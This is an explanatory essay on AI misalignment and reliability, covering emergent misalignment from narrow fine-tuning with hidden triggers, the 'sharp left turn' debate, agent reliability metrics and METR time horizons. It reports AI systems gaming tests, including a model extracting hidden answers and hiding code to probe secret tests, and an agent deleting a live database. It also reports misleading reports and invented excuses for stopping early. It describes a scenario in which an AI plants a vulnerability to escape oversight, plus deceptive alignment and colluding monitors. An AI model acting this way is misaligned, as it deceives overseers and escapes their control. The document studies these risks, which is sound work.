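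A system that cared only about its score would cheat wherever cheating raised that score, but it would have no obvious reason to misbehave elsewhere. Misbehaviour that spreads beyond the scored tasks therefore looks more like a change of character than the pursuit of reward. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found some support for this inside a model. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data acted on the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity, and these directions existed before any fine-tuning. Suppressing them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% of answers to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly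 predict its scores on particular questions afterwards. Fine-tuning may therefore bring out a character that the model had already learned to imitate, rather than build a new goal. Why such narrow data has such broad effects is still an open question.

Dubiński and colleagues tested three of the remedies developers have tried: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable. The last is called inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has used it to train its production models. All three can make a model look well behaved on the usual test questions, but the misbehaviour often returned when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the bad training data.

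In one experiment, researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. They then asked the models the same general questions with and without an instruction to write the answer in a Python template.

| Test | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction, mixes with up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Python instruction, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
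| Python instruction, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The trigger can be unrelated to code. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to somebody bored on a fishing trip, but never to somebody bored on a road trip. In a separate experiment, models trained on insecure code could still misbehave when prompts contained hints of code, even after 10,000 examples of good conversation. Inoculation prompting also left triggers, including statements that resembled the original prompt but meant the opposite. The method worked better when the training examples came from the model itself or included written-out reasoning, though some misbehaviour remained.

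GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course version used for comparison also misbehaved significantly when the test questions mentioned educational purposes. The framing had limited where the misbehaviour appeared but had not removed it.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned how much the measurements show. They reproduced emergent misalignment by training Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, on risky financial advice. They then asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model judge the answers. Training on about 40 examples of sound advice sharply reduced the misbehaviour, and a second round of training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Part of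 the apparent change in values was therefore a response to the length of the examples.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable overall, and it may then give harmful advice because it no longer knows better, which can be mistaken for bad goals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, but cites evidence that the usual score for it changes substantially with the judge and the threshold, and does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. The fish-recipe model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, when the questions were unrelated to fish. Its harmful answers are therefore hard to attribute to a general loss of capability.

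These results show that training on bad conduct can change a model's dispositions far outside the training examples, but they are weaker evidence about its goals. The CoinRun agent kept going in one direction through level after level, whereas these models mostly gave single answers to single questions, and a request for a Python template could change how they behaved. One harmful answer doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal of its own, because it would have to pursue such a goal across many situations.

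### Which generalises further

If skills usually carry over to new situations better than good goals do, systems will become more dangerous as they become more able. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that an AI system will at some point become able to master fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will not keep up. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

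Soares argues that training tends to make any system generally competent, because it learns the same lessons about accurate thinking and good planning from many different tasks. But a competent system could be pursuing almost anything, and no comparable force pulls its objective towards what people want. He adds that competence can undo earlier safety training. For example, a system that allowed shutdown out of habit may come to see that staying switched on would help it reach its goal.

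His colleague Yudkowsky described the asymmetry by saying that when a belief is wrong, "reality hits back", a phrase quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the AI company Goodfire, gives an example. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that answers to problems about logarithms nearly always begin with a 2. When it uses one of these answers to design a bridge, the calculation fails, and the model has a reason to find the error whatever it wants the bridge for. If the model has also learned to like making people dependent on it, no calculation will fail as a result. The model might decide to change that desire, but it would be judging by its other desires, which could also be wrong.

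The main example on this side is human evolution, which Christiano also used to show that a system's motive can differ from its training objective. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex, which led to more descendants. When their abilities took them far beyond the conditions in which they evolved, they kept the desire but invented contraception. Critics doubt that we can learn much about AI from this. In a reply to Soares's post, one critic pointed out that evolution selects behaviour directly, while some AI designs separately learn a picture of the world and a measure of success, then plan using both. This should help their goals to generalise, though the critic did not think it would be enough to solve the problem.

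Beren Millidge argues the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He thinks judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so good judgment should carry over further to new situations. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Small children know what they want long before they can get it, and can recognise when an unfamiliar situation has gone wrong. In current AI systems, the component that scores answers is often a small addition to a much larger model. Language models are also trained on an enormous amount of human discussion about values, so they acquire a fairly good understanding of those values with little extra work. And a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can cautiously assume it is bad, whereas uncertainty about how to act is much harder to handle.

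Much of this could be true without contradicting Soares. Millidge gives good reasons to expect that a capable system will *know* what people value. Soares worries about whether the system will act on that knowledge, and he says in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him much. Millidge admits that he does not fully understand how to instil values in a system, and that a powerful system trained directly against a weaker scorer may find and exploit the scorer's errors.

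CoinRun illustrates Soares's asymmetry well. An agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is to go right both need to avoid lava, so every level with lava trains that skill in either agent. Training can separate the two goals only on levels where the coin is not at the far right. The experiment also counts against the idea that judgement generalises better than action, since the critic assigned high value to the wall regardless of the coin. But the critic was trained only on the game, and Millidge's strongest argument concerns systems that have learned about human values from human writing, so CoinRun hardly tests it.

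The language-model experiments do test it, and they partly support both men. The fish-recipe model could answer the person on the road trip harmlessly, so it evidently still knew what a harmless answer is. Yet a change of setting sometimes made it answer differently, which is a mild form of Soares's gap between knowing and acting. However, the gap appeared because researchers had trained the model on poisonous recipes, not because it had become more capable. The experiments also show how far a lesson about conduct can spread from a few thousand examples. Good character might spread as easily as bad, though the trouble Rao and colleagues had with response length is a reason not to assume so.

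None of these experiments included the event that Soares predicts, a large jump in ability after the goal has formed. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that passed certain thresholds of ability without the turn. He also concedes that people who doubt his view now may go on doubting it until it is too late.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people stay closely involved, they can say whether they want each new option a system discovers, just as someone who has no idea how to make a plague can still firmly oppose making one. If the system invents and chooses options by itself for long periods, it will find many that nobody has given it an opinion on. The review leans towards pessimism because it doubts people can stay involved at every step.

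## What reliability is, and whether it grows with capability

Soares expects AI systems to become far more capable than they are now. If greater capability also removed mistakes, safety researchers could concentrate on the systems' motivation and rely on ordinary progress to fix honest errors. But a system that can do a task will not necessarily do it reliably.

### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

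In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A component or a whole system can have either property without the other, so a machine whose parts never fail can still be unsafe. Leveson rejects the assumption that such a machine must be safe, which she considers one of the most pervasive in engineering.

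The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how reliable parts can cause an accident. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal, as such legs normally do. The software engineers had been told that this signal meant the craft had landed, so their program shut down the descent engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Making either more reliable would not have helped, because the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

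Unreliable behaviour can also be safe. Operators who ignore the prescribed procedure are unreliable by definition, but they have often prevented accidents this way when the procedure was wrong for the situation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, operators contributed to a serious accident in 1979 by following their training. Engineers can also design a machine so that a broken part stops it without hurting anyone.

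Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage.

Leveson defines reliability relative to a specification, so a system can be reliable even if its specification is wrong. The lander's software resembles an AI system that skilfully pursues a badly specified goal. Capability reliability is broader because it also covers the severity of failures, which Leveson would count under safety. A single reliability score may therefore combine how often a system fails with how much harm those failures do.

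### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any error ruins the whole task. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% success per step, a system completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes them about 90% of the time. But if people respond to the improvement by giving it tasks of 1,000 steps, its success rate falls back to about 37%.

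The calculation underestimates the success rate of systems that notice and repair their own errors. A system that gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step. The calculation overestimates success when one mistake leads to others, as when an agent misreads a file early on and bases the rest of its work on the misreading. It also counts all failures equally, although one may waste an afternoon and another may permanently destroy records.

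### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from success. The researchers studied AI agents, in this case language models that use tools such as a web browser or a customer database. They derived four dimensions of reliability and twelve metrics from practices in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

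| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Tool faults; changes in data formats and tools; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
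| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how harmful is this? | Compliance; severity of harm |

Calibration means that an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about the ones it gets wrong. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score combines both properties.

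The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA contains 165 questions that require skills such as browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Another group had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

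Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and simulated tool faults, with a 20% chance of a fault per call. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and a separate language model checked whether it had broken any rules.

The formula for outcome consistency uses *p̂*, the share of runs of one task that succeed:

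*consistency* = (2*p̂* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has a *p̂* of 0.8, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.36. The metric is the average of this score over all tasks. Five successes give a score of 1, and so do five failures, because the metric measures repeatability rather than skill. Consistent failure has some value, since a company that knows its agent always gets refunds wrong can send every refund to a person.

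The preprint's formula gave zero whenever the five runs did not all agree, so this agent would have scored 0 instead of 0.36. Readers noticed the mistake, and the final version, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, corrects it.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average.

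### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Accuracy, the share of tasks that agents completed successfully, rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists 15 agents, with accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, so reliability tends to rise with capability.

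| Average score | Six most accurate agents | Other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Most of the difference is in predictability, and some of that may reflect accuracy. Predictability is measured by the Brier score, which equals accuracy for an agent that always claims complete certainty. Such an agent would score as more predictable just by failing less often, even if it got no better at recognising its failures. Consistency, which has less of this problem, differs much less between the groups.

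The separate metrics also improved unevenly. Recent models are better calibrated and break fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation on τ-bench. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Most agents handle tool faults well, but many do worse when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning.

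Agents are still inconsistent. They tend to choose similar kinds of action each time they attempt a task, but in a different order, and they often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more between runs. They also suspect that calibration and compliance improved because developers trained for them, although the companies keep their training methods secret. If so, these improvements came from deliberate work and not just from greater capability.

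The evidence is limited to two sets of tasks. Each used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold could give different results. The researchers chose settings that reduce random variation where models allowed it, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. The language model that judges safety can also make mistakes.

The severity scale is a more serious limitation for long-term safety, because it counts the worst violations (weighted 1) only four times as much as minor ones (weighted 0.25). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning most are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An agent that deletes a company's live database, as one from the software company Replit did in 2025, does far more than four times the harm of a clumsy reply.

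An agent capable enough never to fail would not need a separate measure of reliability, because it would also be perfectly consistent and could be certain of every answer. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint, estimates that autonomous agents in high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue.

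They also acknowledge that a straight line through the preprint's results would reach perfect reliability within three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. This is plausible, but they say it remains to be seen.

Even a perfect reliability score would not show that an agent is trying to do what its user wants. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. For example, a skilled thief who keeps a shop's accounts would score well on all three measures.

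### Half the time or four times in five

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, mostly on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Its 80% horizon is the length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

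In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 14 hours 30 minutes with a 50% success rate, but tasks of only 1 hour 3 minutes with an 80% success rate. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 50% chance of completing 14.5 hours of work would have an 80% chance of completing about a third of that, or 4.7 hours. The model evidently failed many fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length.

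An 80% horizon is a stricter test than a 50% horizon, but neither measures how consistent a model is. Suppose one model always succeeds on four hour-long tasks and always fails a fifth, while another succeeds on each of the five tasks 80% of the time. Both have an 80% success rate, but the formula for outcome consistency gives the first a score of 1 and the second about 0.36. The first is much easier to manage because its owner can learn which task not to give it.

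The estimates are also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that by April, METR's 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so the tests could hardly show how far above 16 hours the model's figure might be.

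METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

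A program either passes its tests or doesn't, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. Judgement is harder to train because people may disagree about the right answer or learn it only much later. A system could therefore become very good at programming while its judgement about which programs to run improved more slowly.

### When cheating counts as success

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how it treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests.

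| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tests. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR believed that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

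How to score cheating depends on what the measurement is for. A student who steals the answers to an exam hasn't shown that he knows the subject, but he has shown some skill at stealing. Similarly, a company that wants honest programming work should count a model's cheating as failure, while someone who wants to know how much damage the model could do might reasonably count it as evidence of ability. The model's behaviour is the same in either case, so its measured capability depends on a judgement about which goal it should have been pursuing.

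This also affects the comparison with reliability, because a low score may come from a model that cannot do a task consistently or from one that can but takes a forbidden shortcut. Rabanser and colleagues had a similar problem with GAIA, where some agents went straight to websites that published the answers. The researchers blocked access to common copies and removed other routes to the answers before producing the final results.

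METR concentrated on capability because it thinks limited capability does more than alignment to prevent current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. It considers these models too weak to cause one, whatever they are trying to do. It expects alignment to become more important as capabilities improve. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

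### Will the market make AI reliable?

Companies have a commercial reason to make their systems reliable. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. The May 2026 commentary *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that another record for autonomous work won't by itself persuade large American companies to hand over control. A developer that made its agents reliable enough to trust could sell them for work that customers now keep for people.

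Customers also notice ordinary failures and can go elsewhere. Courts and tribunals can make companies pay for some of the harm. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a man whom its chatbot had wrongly told he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Calibration and compliance have improved, as one would expect if such pressures were working. If these pressures are enough, extra safety research on reliability would add little.

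The objection is that markets reward average success much more than avoiding rare disasters. For example, a firm with assets of £1 million might compare two agents for processing invoices. The first fails on 5% of tasks, and each failure costs £10 to fix. The second fails on 3%, at the same cost per failure, but once in ten million tasks it also does £100 million of damage, mostly to other people. Including the disaster, the first costs society an average of £0.50 per task and the second £10.30.

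The firm would have a 99.9% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without seeing the disaster, so the second agent would look cheaper. Even if the firm knew about the risk, it could not lose more than its £1 million of assets. That potential loss would add an expected £0.10 per task to the second agent's ordinary cost of £0.30, so the more dangerous agent would still be cheaper for the firm.

Testing won't easily correct this. To be 95% confident that an agent causes a disaster less than once in ten million tasks, a tester would need to run about 30 million independent trials under realistic conditions without a disaster. Buyers usually have much less information. In comments to the American standards agency NIST, Princeton University researchers said current benchmarks focus almost exclusively on accuracy.

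People can also hide unreliability by correcting mistakes before they do harm. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers reviewed their output. The commercial success of such a product is poor evidence that it would be safe without that review.

Competition can undermine safety even in industries where everyone knows the danger. Leveson describes strong pressure on companies to take shortcuts and put cost and schedule first. On the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the first officer normally stayed on deck to check that a crewman had closed the doors. On the day the ferry capsized in 1987, he had returned to the wheelhouse early to keep to the timetable, which was common practice. This saved a little time on every voyage and did no harm until the day nobody closed the doors.

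Aviation shows that a commercial industry can make catastrophic failures extremely rare, but competition alone did not achieve this. The American regulator sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and aircraft must be certified before they enter service. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that AI agents similarly meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before a company lets them work unsupervised. Commercial pressure will probably reduce the everyday errors that customers can see and factor into what they pay, but there is much less reason to expect it to prevent the rare, severe errors that matter most for long-term safety.

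## The case for putting motivation first

Researchers who put motivation first can accept that the market may not prevent rare, severe errors. They claim that bad motivation would do more harm than honest error, is more likely to do severe harm, or is a better target for extra safety research. Christiano, Shah and Shah's colleagues at Google DeepMind have argued for putting motivation first in several places since 2018. Their case rests on five premises, which address different questions.

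| Premise | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently competent system shapes the future according to its intentions. | Bad motivation does more harm |
| 2. A system that is trying to help makes mostly small, correctable errors, but a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal can be disastrous. | Bad motivation does more harm |
| 3. A well-motivated system helps people repair its defects, while a badly motivated one may hide them. | Bad motivation is more likely to cause lasting harm |
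| 4. Mistakes have no adversary behind them, so ordinary safety engineering works. | Severe harm from mistakes is less likely |
| 5. Companies will build competence anyway. | Extra research does more good on motivation |

### 1. Intentions shape the future

In his 2018 exchange with Dai, Christiano gave a four-step argument for worrying about motivation:

1. If people built AI with their current understanding, there is a good chance that it would not be trying to do what they wanted, or anything close enough to give the future substantial value.
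2. If the AI were competent enough, its intentions would probably shape the future.
3. There is a significant risk that people will be able to build such AI before they understand it well enough.
4. There is a significant risk that they will build it anyway.

The claim about intentions explains why the harm would be so large, and the other steps concern how likely that harm is. Christiano said each step needed more argument, and his reason for ranking motivation first was "entirely quantitative and very empirically contingent". He thought there was more than a one in three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective" years, which need not match calendar years. In that case, he expected misalignment to destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value. A third of 20%, spread over 20 years, is a loss of about 0.3% a year.

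A system might be "competent enough" at business or warfare to gain great power while its judgement lagged behind, as METR's tests suggest it does in current models. A new managing director, for example, can take complete control of a company and then misread the market, so that his decisions bankrupt it even though he intended it to succeed.

Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures, also from 2018, is one reply. In a benign failure, a system performs badly because it meets a situation it can't handle. In a malign failure, it stays competent but uses its intelligence for a goal nobody intended. He accepted that benign failures could be catastrophic when the stakes are high, just as human incompetence can be, but they don't systematically work against human values. The director who misread the market doesn't want to repeat his error, while a director who is looting the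 company will look for a new method whenever the auditors block the old one. If people can repair most errors, and no single error is too severe to recover from, a persistent intention should matter more in the long run.

People might also refuse to give AI systems so much power. But Christiano argued in AXRP (2021) that if people handed over most of their work, they could eventually be unable to take it back, because AI systems would be doing nearly everything in the world and wouldn't want them to. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he adds that such systems would think very quickly and know far more about their fields than any human. Today, people often have to understand an AI system quite well to deploy it, but AI may take over that job too. This argument assumes bad motivation from the start, since well-motivated systems would hand the work back if people asked.

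### 2. Small errors and slightly wrong goals

Shah argued that a system trying to do what people want could make mistakes, but seemed much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He was more worried about a system that maximises a fixed score, because Goodhart's law can make even a small error in the score disastrous.

Reported crime is a good example. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year, residents report all of them, and the council tells the police chief to reduce the number of reports. He can spend money on patrols. The first £1 million prevents 200 burglaries, the second 100 and the third 50. Or he can make burglaries harder to report, with longer forms and shorter opening hours. Each £1 million spent this way reduces reports by 150 but prevents no burglaries.

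| Budget | What the chief buys | Reported burglaries | Actual burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | Patrols | 800 | 800 |
| £5 million | £1 million of patrols, £4 million of obstruction | 200 | 800 |

With the small budget, the number of reports tracks burglaries perfectly. With the large one, reports fall by another 600, but the chief prevents no more burglaries. The measure is the same, but the larger budget lets the chief exploit the difference between reports and crimes.

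Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) predicts that powerful AI will widen the gap throughout society between what is easy to measure and what people actually want. Machines can learn by trial and error to reduce complaints about crime, increase profits or persuade somebody of something, because the results are easy to measure quickly. Preventing crime, giving customers something of value or helping a person find out what is true requires understanding why an action leads to good results. Christiano expects AI-driven law enforcement eventually to reduce complaints by hiding its failures and manipulating citizens. He thinks people will notice and improve the measures for a while, but that this task will later become too complicated for them and they will give it to systems that also pursue something easy to measure.

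A police chief who was trying to protect residents would treat the reports as evidence of crime. If he discovered that long forms were discouraging people from reporting burglaries, he would shorten them, even though the number of reports would rise.

But a helper must also act on some idea of what people want, and it could pursue a wrong idea just as hard as a right one. Christiano raised this problem himself, using the example of a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even a little wrong, the search will tend to find strategies that exploit the error. The system may sincerely be trying to help, but its incompetence would systematically work against the person's values.

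Christiano's answer was to aim for corrigible rather than optimal behaviour, so that people could change a system's course before its error did too much damage. Shah likewise hoped that slightly wrong motivations would tend to improve, which he compared to a basin of attraction. In 2018 Christiano called his own hope "highly speculative". The premise for putting motivation first is therefore much stronger for a system whose motivation includes restraint than for one that only wants to help as much as possible.

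### 3. Defects that a system reports or hides

A well-motivated system has reason to ask questions, accept correction and warn people when it is unsure, while a badly motivated one may stay silent and resist correction.

Shah and colleagues describe how an AI system at a software company could learn the wrong goal and escape oversight. The company rewards the system for the number of its code changes that go live, and the system learns to pursue that number instead of good code. It writes mediocre tests that its code easily passes, and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and check it less. It then submits a change with a hidden vulnerability, which later lets it deploy code without any oversight.

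Shah and colleagues were most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want, and deliberately takes power away from them to achieve it. They expected flawed training signals to be very common, and they expected systems to get better at planning as they became more capable. They were least certain that training would produce an unwanted long-term goal, which they had not yet observed in 2025.

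Good test results may not reveal that a system is seeking influence. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* points out that such a system would do well in training, because doing well is a good way to get influence. If developers then gave more power to systems that seemed nice, seeming nice would become the best way to gain power. Christiano also worried that people who were good at stopping small failures might never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them of a worse one.

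However, a well-motivated system can report only the defects it knows about, so it can hardly warn anyone about a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense. It may also be unaware that its work is poor. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reported that AI systems' outputs on very hard tasks were quite often extremely misleading, or wrong about something important because another AI system had misled them. Some systems invented nonsensical excuses for stopping early, and it was hard to tell whether they believed them. This account comes mostly from one author's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and is not a measurement. Still, it illustrates why an overseer can't always tell from a false report whether the system was confused or deceptive.

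When someone else finds a fault in an honest but confused system, the system has no reason to hide the evidence or resist repair, though a deceptive one might do both. Making the honest system better at recognising its own errors would make its warnings more useful, whereas a deceptive system could use the same ability to decide what to hide. The benefit of good motivation therefore depends partly on how well the system knows itself, which is a matter of reliability.

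### 4. Mistakes have no adversary

Shah and colleagues left mistakes out of their 2025 plan because nobody intends them. In deliberate misuse the user is an adversary, and in misalignment the AI system is. This matters because an adversary can seek out a flaw that an accident would rarely hit. If one of a warehouse's 1,000 doors has a faulty lock, a visitor who leans on a door by accident will almost certainly find that it holds. A burglar will keep trying doors until one opens, and a dishonest employee may already know which one to use.

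They argue that testing and other standard safety practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI. Where people expect attacks, their defences against deliberate harm should also stop accidents. In fields such as industrial safety, where accidents are the main concern, engineers already take precautions. They therefore estimate that mistakes are less likely than misuse or misalignment to do severe harm. They admit that the human record looks good partly because an incident must do a lot of damage to count as severe.

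They also propose four ways to reduce the risk further:

- Make AI systems more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information.
- Keep them out of situations with extreme stakes. The leaders of the United States and China, for example, have affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Use a shield, which checks that each action is safe before the system carries it out. Engineers did this with an AI system that cooled data centres.
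- Deploy systems in stages, starting where little is at stake and fixing problems before moving on, as developers of self-driving cars do.

Shah and colleagues name two settings where mistakes could most plausibly cause severe harm. One is scientific research, where an AI system might invent a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. They suggest that if scientists had not already warned about "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, a system could have developed it without understanding the risks. The other is military use, because competition may push armed forces to deploy systems despite the danger. These exceptions are large if AI comes to do much of the world's research and fighting.

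Their estimate also covers only harm from a fairly short sequence of outputs. Their plan also leaves out harm that builds up over a long time, which they class as a structural risk because people in principle have plenty of time to counteract it. If a well-meaning AI adviser slowly made a government's decisions worse over 20 years, the harm would probably not count as a mistake by their definition.

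### Copies of the same mistake

The comparison with human mistakes is weakest where many copies of one AI system do the same job. Suppose 10,000 pharmacists each have a 1% chance of misjudging the safe dose of a new drug. If their errors are independent, about 100 of them get it wrong, and doctors can compare their patients with everyone else's. Now suppose every pharmacy uses a copy of the same AI system, and all the copies reason identically. There is a 1% chance that they all get the dose wrong. The expected number of errors is still 100, but a single misjudgement could poison patients across a country.

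Correlated errors also make repeated checks less useful. If three reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in a million cases. But suppose a tenth of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share. Then all three will miss the flaw about once in 1,000 cases. A shield that runs on the same model as the system it checks may share that system's blind spots.

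Dung and Mai (2025) point out that the success of defence in depth, the practice of using several safeguards so that some will hold if others fail, depends on how far the safeguards' failures are correlated. They were writing about techniques for aligning AI, so correlation is also a problem for protection against bad motivation. It may be a worse problem there, because Shah and colleagues warn that an AI monitor might be misaligned and choose not to report another system's bad behaviour, while honest copies share blind spots only by accident.

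Real copies would not be perfectly correlated, since they would have different information, and current agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. But a shock can push many systems into unfamiliar situations at once. Christiano describes a "correlated automation failure", in which a few automated systems react badly to a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, making conditions stranger for other systems, which then begin to fail too. He thinks his scenario differs from a normal accident because it leaves behind powerful systems that seek influence and that people probably can't get rid of. Well-motivated systems that made a correlated mistake could help with repairs afterwards, though this advantage matters little if nobody survives the mistake.

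Testing also has limits even without an adversary. In 2018 Christiano considered training one system to search for inputs that would make another fail catastrophically, and imagined that finding the *N*th failure took 2<sup>*N*</sup> seconds. At that rate a year's search would find 24 failures, and a thousand years' search would find only ten more. The world is far more varied than any test, so many failures that the testers had missed would occur in use.

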